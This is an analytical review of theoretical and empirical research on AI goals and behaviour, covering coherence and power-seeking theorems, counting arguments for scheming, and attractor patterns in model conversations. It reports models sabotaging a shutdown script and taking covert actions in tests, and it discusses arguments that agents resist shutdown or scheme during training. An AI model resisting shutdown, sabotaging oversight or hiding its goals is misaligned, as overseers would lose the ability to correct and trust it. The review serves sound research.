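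*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) replaces $\Phi$ with a simpler quantity, "intrinsic information", and uses it as a reward in training. The calculation treats each output token as the system's current state. But a token is a piece of text, and under IIT a system's state belongs to physical units that act on one another. The paper says that the features it rewards don't imply that a model is conscious. The measure may be useful as a reward, but it can't test IIT.

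*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, extends the unfolding argument without using measurements. Hoel argues that a language model is too close to simpler systems with the same inputs and outputs, and that no testable and non-trivial theory could call those simpler systems conscious. He contrasts current models with humans, who keep learning. The conclusion depends on his conditions for an acceptable theory, which a supporter of IIT would reject for the same reasons as before.

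A language model's low surprise at human text is very weak evidence for the free energy principle. Developers train the model to lower this surprise, measured as $-\ln p$ of the next token, so a low value shows that the training worked. The training would work whether or not persisting things in general minimise free energy. In 2023, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described language models as unusual active inference agents that lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Their more specific suggestion was that models might start changing the world to fit their predictions if developers closed the loop. An experimenter could test this by letting a model edit a document that it must later predict, and checking whether it makes the document more predictable even when its task gives it no reason to.

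## Theorems about the goals and limits of AI systems

Anyone with access to a language model could run that editing experiment. Several influential arguments in AI safety concern future systems, so they rely on theorems rather than experiments. The proofs are mostly sound, and the disputes are about whether a trained model would satisfy their assumptions.

### Coherence arguments

Suppose a model prefers water to tea, coffee to water and tea to coffee, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader who finds it holding tea can sell it water, then coffee, then tea again. The model ends up back with tea and has lost three pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs in a similar way. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60%, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents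 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not it rains.

This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming will buy the water and stop, because buying the coffee would lead it back to tea, which it likes less than water. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, sets a stricter standard, under which the pump must make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance what choices it would face.

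Many writers on AI safety have concluded from such cases that any agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If tea has a utility of 1, coffee 0.6 and water 0, such an agent prefers a guaranteed coffee to a coin flip between tea and water, because the coin flip has an expected utility of only 0.5. These writers argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses and will therefore maximise expected utility. They often add that such systems would gather resources and resist shutdown, since both would help the systems achieve most goals.

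The theorem that papers on the goals of AI systems cite most often is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers $A$ to $B$, prefers $B$ to $A$, or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$ |
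| Independence | If $A$ is better than $B$, then a coin flip between $A$ and $C$ is better than one between $B$ and $C$, and the same holds for other odds |
| Continuity | If $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ than $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$, and another is worse |

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is too weak to be alarming. As Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed, anyone who knows how an agent behaves can write down a utility function that it maximises. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action, and define

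$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can give an agent a score of 1 for whatever it does at each step and a lower score for any other behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, but nobody would expect it to seize resources or resist being switched off.

One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The twitching robot's utility function predicts nothing, because we can write it down only if we already know every twitch. A utility function over outcomes, such as the money in an account, does predict what an agent will do in new situations.

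johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, therefore works with values that depend only on the state of the world at some final time. With that restriction, some behaviour fits no strict ranking of outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach both the library and the park from either of two starting points. If it goes to the library from one and to the park from the other, it can't be maximising any strict ranking of where it ends up.

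The restriction is an extra premise that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply. A commenter on Shah's post imagined a classroom stock-market game in which the pupils only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers and don't care about winning. They would pass up easy profits and still get what they wanted. Another commenter replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who behave coherently.

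That reply relies on selection instead of rationality, and defenders of coherence arguments say something similar about training. Developers reward models for results, so training should weed out strategies that repeatedly undo their own progress. Grace (2021) similarly argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent that cares somewhat about outcomes has a reason to remove the inconsistencies that keep it from achieving them. Such a pressure from training is plausible, particularly for models trained on long tasks with checkable results. But this is a claim about how training works, so the evidence for it has to come from observing trained models.

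### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* finds that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite links avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

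Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

There is a money pump for gaps too. The agent starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that nothing forces it to make the second swap. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. Nobody can pump such an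 agent through its gaps, yet it doesn't maximise expected utility. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't establish those axioms for an agent with gaps.

One critic combined a money pump with the complete class theorem and presented the result as the coherence theorem that Thornley had said didn't exist. Thornley replied that the pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which doesn't establish transitivity, and that an agent following the rule escapes the pump anyway. Another critic observed that an agent that sticks to its past choices behaves as if it values the egg and the album equally. That holds for a single series of swaps, since an indifferent agent would also refuse the egg minus a dollar. An experimenter could distinguish the two agents by repeatedly starting afresh and offering the album against the egg plus a dollar. An indifferent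 agent would always take the egg and the dollar, while one with a gap in its preferences might still take the album.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that traders can impose sure losses on current language models with both Dutch books and money pumps, and that interventions can reduce these faults. This doesn't refute the coherence argument, which concerns systems advanced enough to notice such losses. A more informative test is whether models become harder to exploit as they become more capable, without training aimed at this. That trend would support Grace's claim of a general pressure. Even a model that nobody could exploit might have preferential gaps or preferences about things other than outcomes, so researchers would have to test for those separately, for example by fitting utility functions to its choices.

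### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

In the coherence argument, the claim that an agent will resist shutdown is only an informal addition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to derive it. The paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

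Here is a small example. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, in which it is off for good. The right branch leads to three rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes. Draw the reward of each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the optimal choice is to go right is

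$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

and with $n$ rooms it would be $n/(n+1)$. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent can obtain from there, over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5 and the entrance to the rooms 0.75.

The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, and the agent should go right in the other 18. In general, the theorem requires one branch to contain a copy of the other, and "most reward functions" means at least half of the rearrangements of any given reward function, leaving ties aside. In Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands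 of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

Turner and colleagues concluded that designers might be unable to switch off a misbehaving agent, because such an agent would generally stop them if it could. They also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

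The three-in-four figure describes the best policies for randomly drawn rewards. Developers, however, choose rewards for a purpose, and training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well. If a developer rewards the agent most for switching off on request, the 18 arrangements that favour staying on don't make the agent more likely to resist. Training can also produce an agent that falls short of the best policy or pursues something other than the reward.

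### Counting the off states

The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

| Off states | Rooms | Share of reward assignments that favour staying on |
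|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 9, all with the same reward | 3 | 75% |

Thorstad sees a dilemma. If the counts do predict behaviour, designers can remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, the number of states, on which the original argument relied, doesn't determine what the agent does. The case in the last row of the table partly avoids the dilemma, because states that always share a reward count as one. But a modeller must then know which states always share a reward under the agent's values, and the theorem doesn't provide that information.

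Thorstad also doubts that rearranged values reveal much about the agent someone actually builds. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had those numbers the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad also objects to the theorem's use of "power" to mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense too. The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

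Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But Tarsney warns that the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

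### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later replaced the assumption that agents are optimal with "retargetability". A decision procedure is retargetable if we can rearrange every setting that makes it choose the smaller of two sets of outcomes into one that makes it choose the larger. If every such setting has $n$ distinct rearrangements that do this, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

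One example is a Pac-Man player controlled by a number from 1 to 6. The player runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival. The theorem is general enough to cover this case, even though nothing in it is optimal or even intelligent. But the theorem does not determine which number a designer will choose, and if the designer always enters 1, the player will die every time.

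Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used assumptions closer to real training. They considered all the goals that would produce the agent's behaviour in training, and supposed that the agent learns one of them at random. They illustrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

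Suppose such an agent is in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training, and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. Its training behaviour places no limits on the rewards of unfamiliar states, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. If the agent prefers to shut down under one goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can visit repeatedly gives a goal under which it prefers to carry on. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that give the agent a preference between the two lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for $n = 9$.

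Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on two of the simplifying assumptions they list. The first is that rewards are never negative. In their model the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect others repeatedly, so it usually gains by continuing. If every further step brought a negative reward, shutting down could be the better choice. The second is that goals are drawn at random. Neural networks usually treat new situations like similar ones from training, so an agent that has often accepted shutdown may well accept it somewhere unfamiliar. Under the paper's assumptions, though, the value the agent places on a new shutdown state would be unrelated to the values it placed on earlier ones.

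Turner has come to share much of the criticism. He initially defended the study of optimal policies when a fellow researcher called it misguided, but later wrote that the researcher had been right and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful. Turner now thinks the 2021 paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain. Training uses reward to adjust the network, which, as Turner and Tadepalli note, doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. Turner considers the 2022 paper better on this point and more relevant to realistic agents. He still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose by weighing outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

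In 2025, Palisade Research reported that certain OpenAI models, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. This matches the conclusion of the power-seeking argument but doesn't show that the theorem explains the behaviour. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model might remove obstacles without valuing open options. An experimenter could test the two explanations by training many agents on different goals and varying the number of states they could reach by avoiding shutdown. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, the share of agents that avoid shutdown should be at least 50% with one such state and at least 75% with three. If the share depended only on whether a task was unfinished, changing the number of states would not affect it.

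### Counting arguments for scheming

AI safety researchers use "scheming" for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In a 2023 report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument that training will probably produce a schemer. It resembles the power-seeking theorems but has no proof behind it. According to the argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to play along during training, whereas a model that isn't scheming must have one of a much narrower range of motives. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

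In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to label 20 photographs as cats or dogs, and we train it on ten of them. There are 1,024 ways to label the other ten, and only 56 of them get eight or more right. If each way were equally likely, the network would have about a 5% chance of doing that well. But networks regularly label new photographs accurately, because training doesn't pick at random from the labellings that fit the training photographs.

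Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one. As the example of the off states showed, the probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. The argument depends on such a goal because it assumes that a schemer and an honest model can act alike in training.

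The disagreement becomes clearer if we write out the odds. Let $N_s$ and $N_h$ be the numbers of scheming and honest goals that fit the training, and let $p_s$ and $p_h$ be the average probabilities that training produces any one of each. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{N_s}{N_h} \times \frac{p_s}{p_h}$$

Counting goals shows only how many scheming goals there are for each honest one. The odds of honesty also depend on how likely training is to reach each goal. If there are a million scheming goals for each honest one, but training is ten million times more likely to reach a given honest goal than a given scheming one, the odds are ten to one in favour of honesty.

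Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he placed more hope in experiments than in theoretical arguments. He had distinguished a strict version of the argument, in which every goal gets equal weight, from a hazy one, in which the many ways to be a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously. Some readers thought Belrose and Pope had defeated the strict version but that the hazy one still provided weak evidence. Turner, whose own theorems count reward functions, sided with Belrose and Pope.

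Other critics disputed the comparison with overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data but fails on new data. They said we know that networks usually avoid overfitting because researchers have spent years finding methods that work. Nobody has had the same chance to practise on schemers, they argued, and a sufficiently capable one might not allow a second attempt. This is a fair reason for caution, but it concerns how much we know about $p_s/p_h$ and doesn't make the first ratio more informative. CoinRun also shows that training can settle on an unintended goal. The agent learned to run to the end of the level because of how its network responded to levels in which the coin was always there, not because of the number of possible goals.

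Experiments can address the second ratio more directly. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that several models took covert actions in tests designed to provoke them. Further training made these actions much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Developers can therefore change how often models deceive, which a count of goals can't account for. But a covert action in one test isn't evidence of a lasting hidden goal. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a schemer that recognised the test would behave well too. After the training, the models mentioned more often that someone might be testing them.

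### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

By contrast, a theorem published in 2024 concerns what AI systems can't do. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations paired with suitable human behaviour. She must find a program of limited size that behaves suitably in new situations slightly more often than chance. Given a standard assumption in complexity theory, they prove that no efficient method can solve this problem in general.

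The conclusion seems natural because there are so many possible situations. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* quotes their estimate that a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ of them, roughly the number of ways to answer 900 yes-or-no questions. It classes the proof as another counting argument and objects that the problems people want to solve aren't random. Suppose a learner has to predict one further answer from those 900. The number of possible combinations is the same whatever rule determines the further answer, but the rule affects how much practice helps. If the further answer is a separate coin flip for each combination, no amount of practice helps with unseen combinations. If it is whichever answer was more common among the 900, a modest number of examples can be enough.

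Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes the objection precise. The proof covers every distribution of examples that a computer could generate efficiently, and its conclusion is about the hardest of these to learn from. Human behaviour is only one source of examples and may be far easier to learn from. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" exactly and show that human data are among the hard cases. They would also have to account for the learning system's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Guerzhoy shows that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is achievable, but doesn't prove that it is.

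In earlier work, van Rooij and Baggio took the intractability of their foraging problem as a sign that the theory needed more constraints. This suggests a more cautious reading of the 2024 theorem, as a good argument that anyone who expects learning to succeed should identify the structure in human data that makes it possible. Supporters of the theorem have instead repeated the strong conclusion, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning.

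Language models give suitable replies in conversation far more often than chance. This counts against applying the theorem to human conversation, because the engineer in the proof only had to do slightly better than chance. It doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which concerns how the resources needed for learning grow in the worst case as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the models are decoys without human-like cognition. But the theorem defines success by behaviour alone, so a decoy that behaves suitably would count as a success.

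## Attractors and potentials inferred from model outputs

Researchers who study existing models can start from the models' outputs instead of from assumptions about future systems. They look for a pattern in the outputs and then ask whether an attractor or a sloping potential would produce it.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 described conversations between two copies of the model, which were given almost no instructions beyond lines such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies were soon discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or near-empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state"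 and said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way.

The evidence included word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" averaged 96 uses per conversation and appeared in all of them, while "eternal" averaged 54 and appeared in all but one. These counts cover whole conversations, so they don't show where a conversation ended up or whether it stayed there. Averages can also hide large differences between conversations. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the total of about 3,000.

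Calling the pattern an "attractor" also implies that a conversation would return to it after a disturbance, but Anthropic reported no disturbances in these conversations. The closest evidence comes from safety evaluations in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Only about 13% of these evaluations reached the same state within 50 turns, but they show that the pattern can arise from very different starting points.

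When the two copies of the model could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually finished before the spiritual part began. The later messages may be what the copies write when the software keeps prompting them after they have said goodbye. If so, the end state depends on the rule against stopping as well as on the model.

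Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to games in which an AI model copies an image repeatedly until it becomes a caricature. On this explanation, each copy of Claude returns a slightly more spiritual version of the message it received, and the small bias adds up. That is compatible with an attractor, and a researcher could test it by using single replies to predict where long conversations will settle. Suppose the researcher scores messages from 0 to 1 for spiritual content, and finds that replies to messages scoring 0.2 average 0.33, while replies to messages scoring 0.9 average 0.85. If the relationship is a straight line, long conversations should settle at about 0.7, where a reply scores the same as the message before it. The researcher could then check this prediction against long conversations, which were not used to make it.

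The pattern changed as Anthropic released new models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations for each of several models. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (72%) and Claude Opus 4 (35%), but performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). According to *Section 7* of the notes, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55% ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, not in bliss. Different models seem to tend toward different topics. The Opus 4 result also depends heavily on the linking assumption. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of that model's conversations in the earlier count, but consciousness was the main topic in only about a third of the later ones.

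### Conversations between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping had seven models from several companies hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, both with copies of themselves and in mixed pairs. A separate program converted each message into a point in a 384-dimensional space. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average position for each topic so that the results would reflect the model more than the topic. When models debated themselves, different models' messages started close together and then moved apart, each model's towards its own region. The same happened when both copies were neutral discussants instead of opponents. The researchers also repeated a few debates with new random draws, and these ended in similar places.

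Ko and Geiping took a separation score above 1 as a sign that a model's region was distinct. The score takes the average squared distance from the model's endings to those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endings. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two models and $D$ is the distance between their centres, the score equals

$$1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A}$$

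which is above 1 whatever the data, as long as endings vary at all. Two models whose endings were scattered in the same way around the same point would each score 2. The published scores run from 1.5 to 4.1, and four of the eight are below 2. (The eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, only debated itself.) The regions may still be distinct, because clouds of points with nearby centres can be easy to tell apart in 384 dimensions, and the paper includes other measures of separation. A clearer check would be to see how often a program can guess which model wrote the ending of a debate on a topic it hasn't seen.

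When two different models debated each other, their endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured each model's "pull" towards its partner, where 0 means it ended where it does when debating itself and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so Ko and Geiping call Haiku a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano malleable.

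The pull would be positive on average even if the partner had no influence, so zero is the wrong baseline. The model's movement and the direction of its partner are both measured from the same point, the ending that the model reached on that topic when it debated itself. If that ending happened to be farther from the partner than the model's endings usually are, almost any other ending would look like a move towards the partner. For example, if the squared distance between two models' typical endings is twice the variance of each model's endings from run to run, a partner with no influence would produce an average pull of about 0.25. A model with more variable endings would also look more malleable.

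The change in distance between partners doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence that the models influence each other. The text of the debates also supports this influence. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves.

None of these results shows a model returning to its usual region after a disturbance, because the partner's influence lasts for the whole debate. We could test this by having GPT-4.1 nano debate Haiku for ten turns and then a copy of itself for many more.

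### A kinetic theory and a claim of chaos

Two physics papers from the summer of 2026 go beyond describing endings. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) paired two copies of GPT-2 and let one send messages without reading the replies. Each run lasted 200 rounds on the shape of the Earth, and each main condition had ten runs. A program labelled every output F (failed), D (a category defined by the program's rules) or O (all others). At a temperature of 0.01, about 4% of the sender's outputs were D, compared with 25% of the receiver's.

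The controls make us fairly confident that messages from another copy changed what GPT-2 wrote in this set-up. Reversing the direction of the messages reversed the difference, and copies that didn't interact showed none. A recording of a third copy worked as well as a live sender, while extra text from the receiver's own past had little effect.

Li and colleagues explain the change with a "kinetic theory", in which outputs move from F to O and from O to D, and back again. Incoming messages supply a "drive" that makes the forward moves more likely. In the long run, the theory gives the three shares as

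$$F : O : D = \frac{c}{\lambda} : 1 : \frac{\mu}{d}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the probabilities of the forward moves and $c$ and $d$ those of the backward ones. The two ratios can be set to match any three shares, so the shares can't test the theory, as with any chain of states. It also assumes that the chance of a move depends only on the present class and the drive, much as Losada's equations assumed that only a meeting's present mood mattered.

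The theory predicts that a stronger drive will reduce failures and increase D, and both happened, but nobody measured the drive separately from its effects. D rose less with five messages in the prompt than with four (by 0.23 instead of 0.30, from three runs each). That would count against the theory if the drive were the number of messages, but Li and colleagues say the drive stands for the whole prompt and its history. Some outputs also went directly between F and D, which the theory leaves out. Those moves would close the chain into a loop, which could violate detailed balance.

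Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, argue that language models show the hallmarks of chaos when they reason step by step. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, switched off random sampling, and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearly identical runs at first grows exponentially,

$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

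and a positive $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the defining sign of chaos. The runs didn't behave like this. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced exactly the same tokens for a while, then one token differed and the texts quickly separated. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, and Jaca and colleagues say that the jumps between tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of $\lambda$.

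In plain terms, a small difference eventually changes one word, and everything after that word changes too. Thinking Machines' answers about Richard Feynman diverged this way, as would the outputs of many programs that base each choice on earlier ones.

A more informative experiment in *Chaos in reason* limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. When each token could draw only on itself, the runs never split. With very short windows they split almost at once, and with long ones they split later. With medium windows they never split, because the altered prompt left the window before it could change a word. This is good evidence that attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens, carries the disturbance forward. The finding holds whether or not the model is chaotic.

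### A potential for words that add up to 100

Song and colleagues claim to have found the first macroscopic physical law in the outputs of language models. They say that models move between outputs much as a physical system in equilibrium moves between states, with transitions that satisfy detailed balance and can be described by a potential. They published their data and code in December 2025, so others can check the claim.

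In their first task, a model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and must answer with another such word. BUZZY qualifies, because 2 + 21 + 26 + 26 + 25 = 100, and so does ATTITUDE. Each word is a state. To give every word $f$ a potential $V(f)$, the researchers minimise what they call the action:

$$S = \sum_{f,g} P(f \to g)\, e^{-[V(f)-V(g)]/2}$$

A step uphill adds much more to this sum than a step downhill. Minimizing the sum therefore gives high values of $V$ to words that the model tends to leave and low values to words that it tends to choose. If there are only two words, and the model moves from $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.2, the minimum is at $V(A) - V(B) = \ln 3$, which is the value that detailed balance requires.

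In mechanics, an action belongs to a path through time, and the laws of motion follow from it. Here the action is a way of fitting a potential, and it will find a best-fitting potential even for a model whose outputs cycle. Song and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the exponential with $\ln(1 + e^{-[V(f)-V(g)]})$. Minimising that version amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which each step counts as a win for the new word over the old one. The potential then ranks the words, with lower values for those more likely to win.

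Each model generated 20,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, and GPT-5 Nano 645. In another experiment, the researchers started chains of ten answers from 100 different words, including nonsense such as ZZXX. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's, usually within the first few steps.

The potential for Claude is its transition counts in another form. All 3,500 recorded steps from PERSONAL went to ATTITUDE, while 31 of 3,542 attempts from ATTITUDE went to PERSONAL. This puts PERSONAL $\ln(3542/31)$, or about 4.7, above ATTITUDE. The other measurable values come from similar comparisons with ATTITUDE, and Claude's data contain no loop of transitions that could have contradicted them.

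Song and colleagues suggest that the potentials may carry over between different kinds of model. The same word has the lowest potential in Claude and Gemini, but the potential of DISCIPLINE is only 0.6 above that of ATTITUDE in Gemini and 6.4 above it in Claude. Because of this difference of 5.8, the ratio between the probabilities of moving from one word to the other and back differs between the two models by a factor of about 330.

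### What the 140 triplets can show

GPT-5 Nano's 645 words form more than 200,000 pairs, but the data contain steps in both directions for only 329 of them, and in only one direction for another 8,805. The 140 triplets come from the 329 two-way pairs and overlap, so they may provide far fewer than 140 independent checks.

For each triplet, Song and colleagues added up the logarithms of the three step probabilities in each direction and plotted one total against the other. Detailed balance requires the two totals to be equal, and the points lie close to the diagonal. But the counts behind them are small, since the model's 19,968 recorded steps cover 9,473 different moves, or about two steps per move.

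Small counts pull the points towards the diagonal. Let $N_f$ be the number of recorded steps out of word $f$, and $n_{fg}$ the number of those that went to $g$. The two totals are

$$\ln(n_{fg}\,n_{gh}\,n_{hf}) - \ln(N_f N_g N_h)$$

$$\ln(n_{fh}\,n_{hg}\,n_{gf}) - \ln(N_f N_g N_h)$$

and the last term is the same in both. If each of the six moves happened once, the totals are equal whatever the model's true probabilities are. If each happened once or twice, the totals can differ by at most $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Meanwhile the shared term spreads the triplets out along the diagonal, because the model left some words much more often than others. Such a plot can show a convincing line even when the true probabilities violate detailed balance.

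A violation would also be hard to detect. With two observations of each move, the difference between the totals has a standard error of about 1.7. A true difference of 3.3, as in the text that went round in circles, would therefore be less than two standard errors from zero. When the researchers compared the fitted potential with all the two-way pairs, they did find systematic deviations from detailed balance where the potential was high.

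A very simple null model would pass the test perfectly. Imagine a model that ignores the word in its prompt and always draws its answer from the same list, giving word $g$ with probability $q(g)$. Then

$$\frac{P(f \to g)}{P(g \to f)} = \frac{q(g)}{q(f)}$$

and detailed balance holds exactly, with $V(f) = -\ln q(f)$. This potential is only a record of the model's favourite words. If the favourites are strong enough, the action is low as well. The paper's supplement includes null controls, but not this one, and Claude and Gemini seem close to it, since they answer ATTITUDE to so many different words.

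Song and colleagues interpret the potential as something like an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, which the model has learned instead of a set of rules and strategies. But a model that ignores its prompt would pass the test without having learned such an estimate.

The researchers could run a much stronger test with the same number of answers, 20,000, by choosing ten words that GPT-5 Nano often moves between and prompting it 2,000 times with each. That would give 45 pairs and 36 independent checks. If a typical move had a probability of 2%, it would occur about 40 times, and the standard error for a triplet would fall from 1.7 to about 0.4. The data would also show whether the model's answers depend on the prompt word at all.

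### A potential for formulas

In the second task, which is closer to practical use, an agent built from several language models searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Each state is a formula. Over ten runs, the agent took 50,228 steps among 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues fitted a potential to these steps and found a correlation of 0.92 between differences in potential and the measured log-ratios.

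This result would be surprising if it held up, because mixing steps from several models would usually break detailed balance even if each model had its own potential. If the mixed steps clearly satisfied detailed balance, that would suggest that the models share something.

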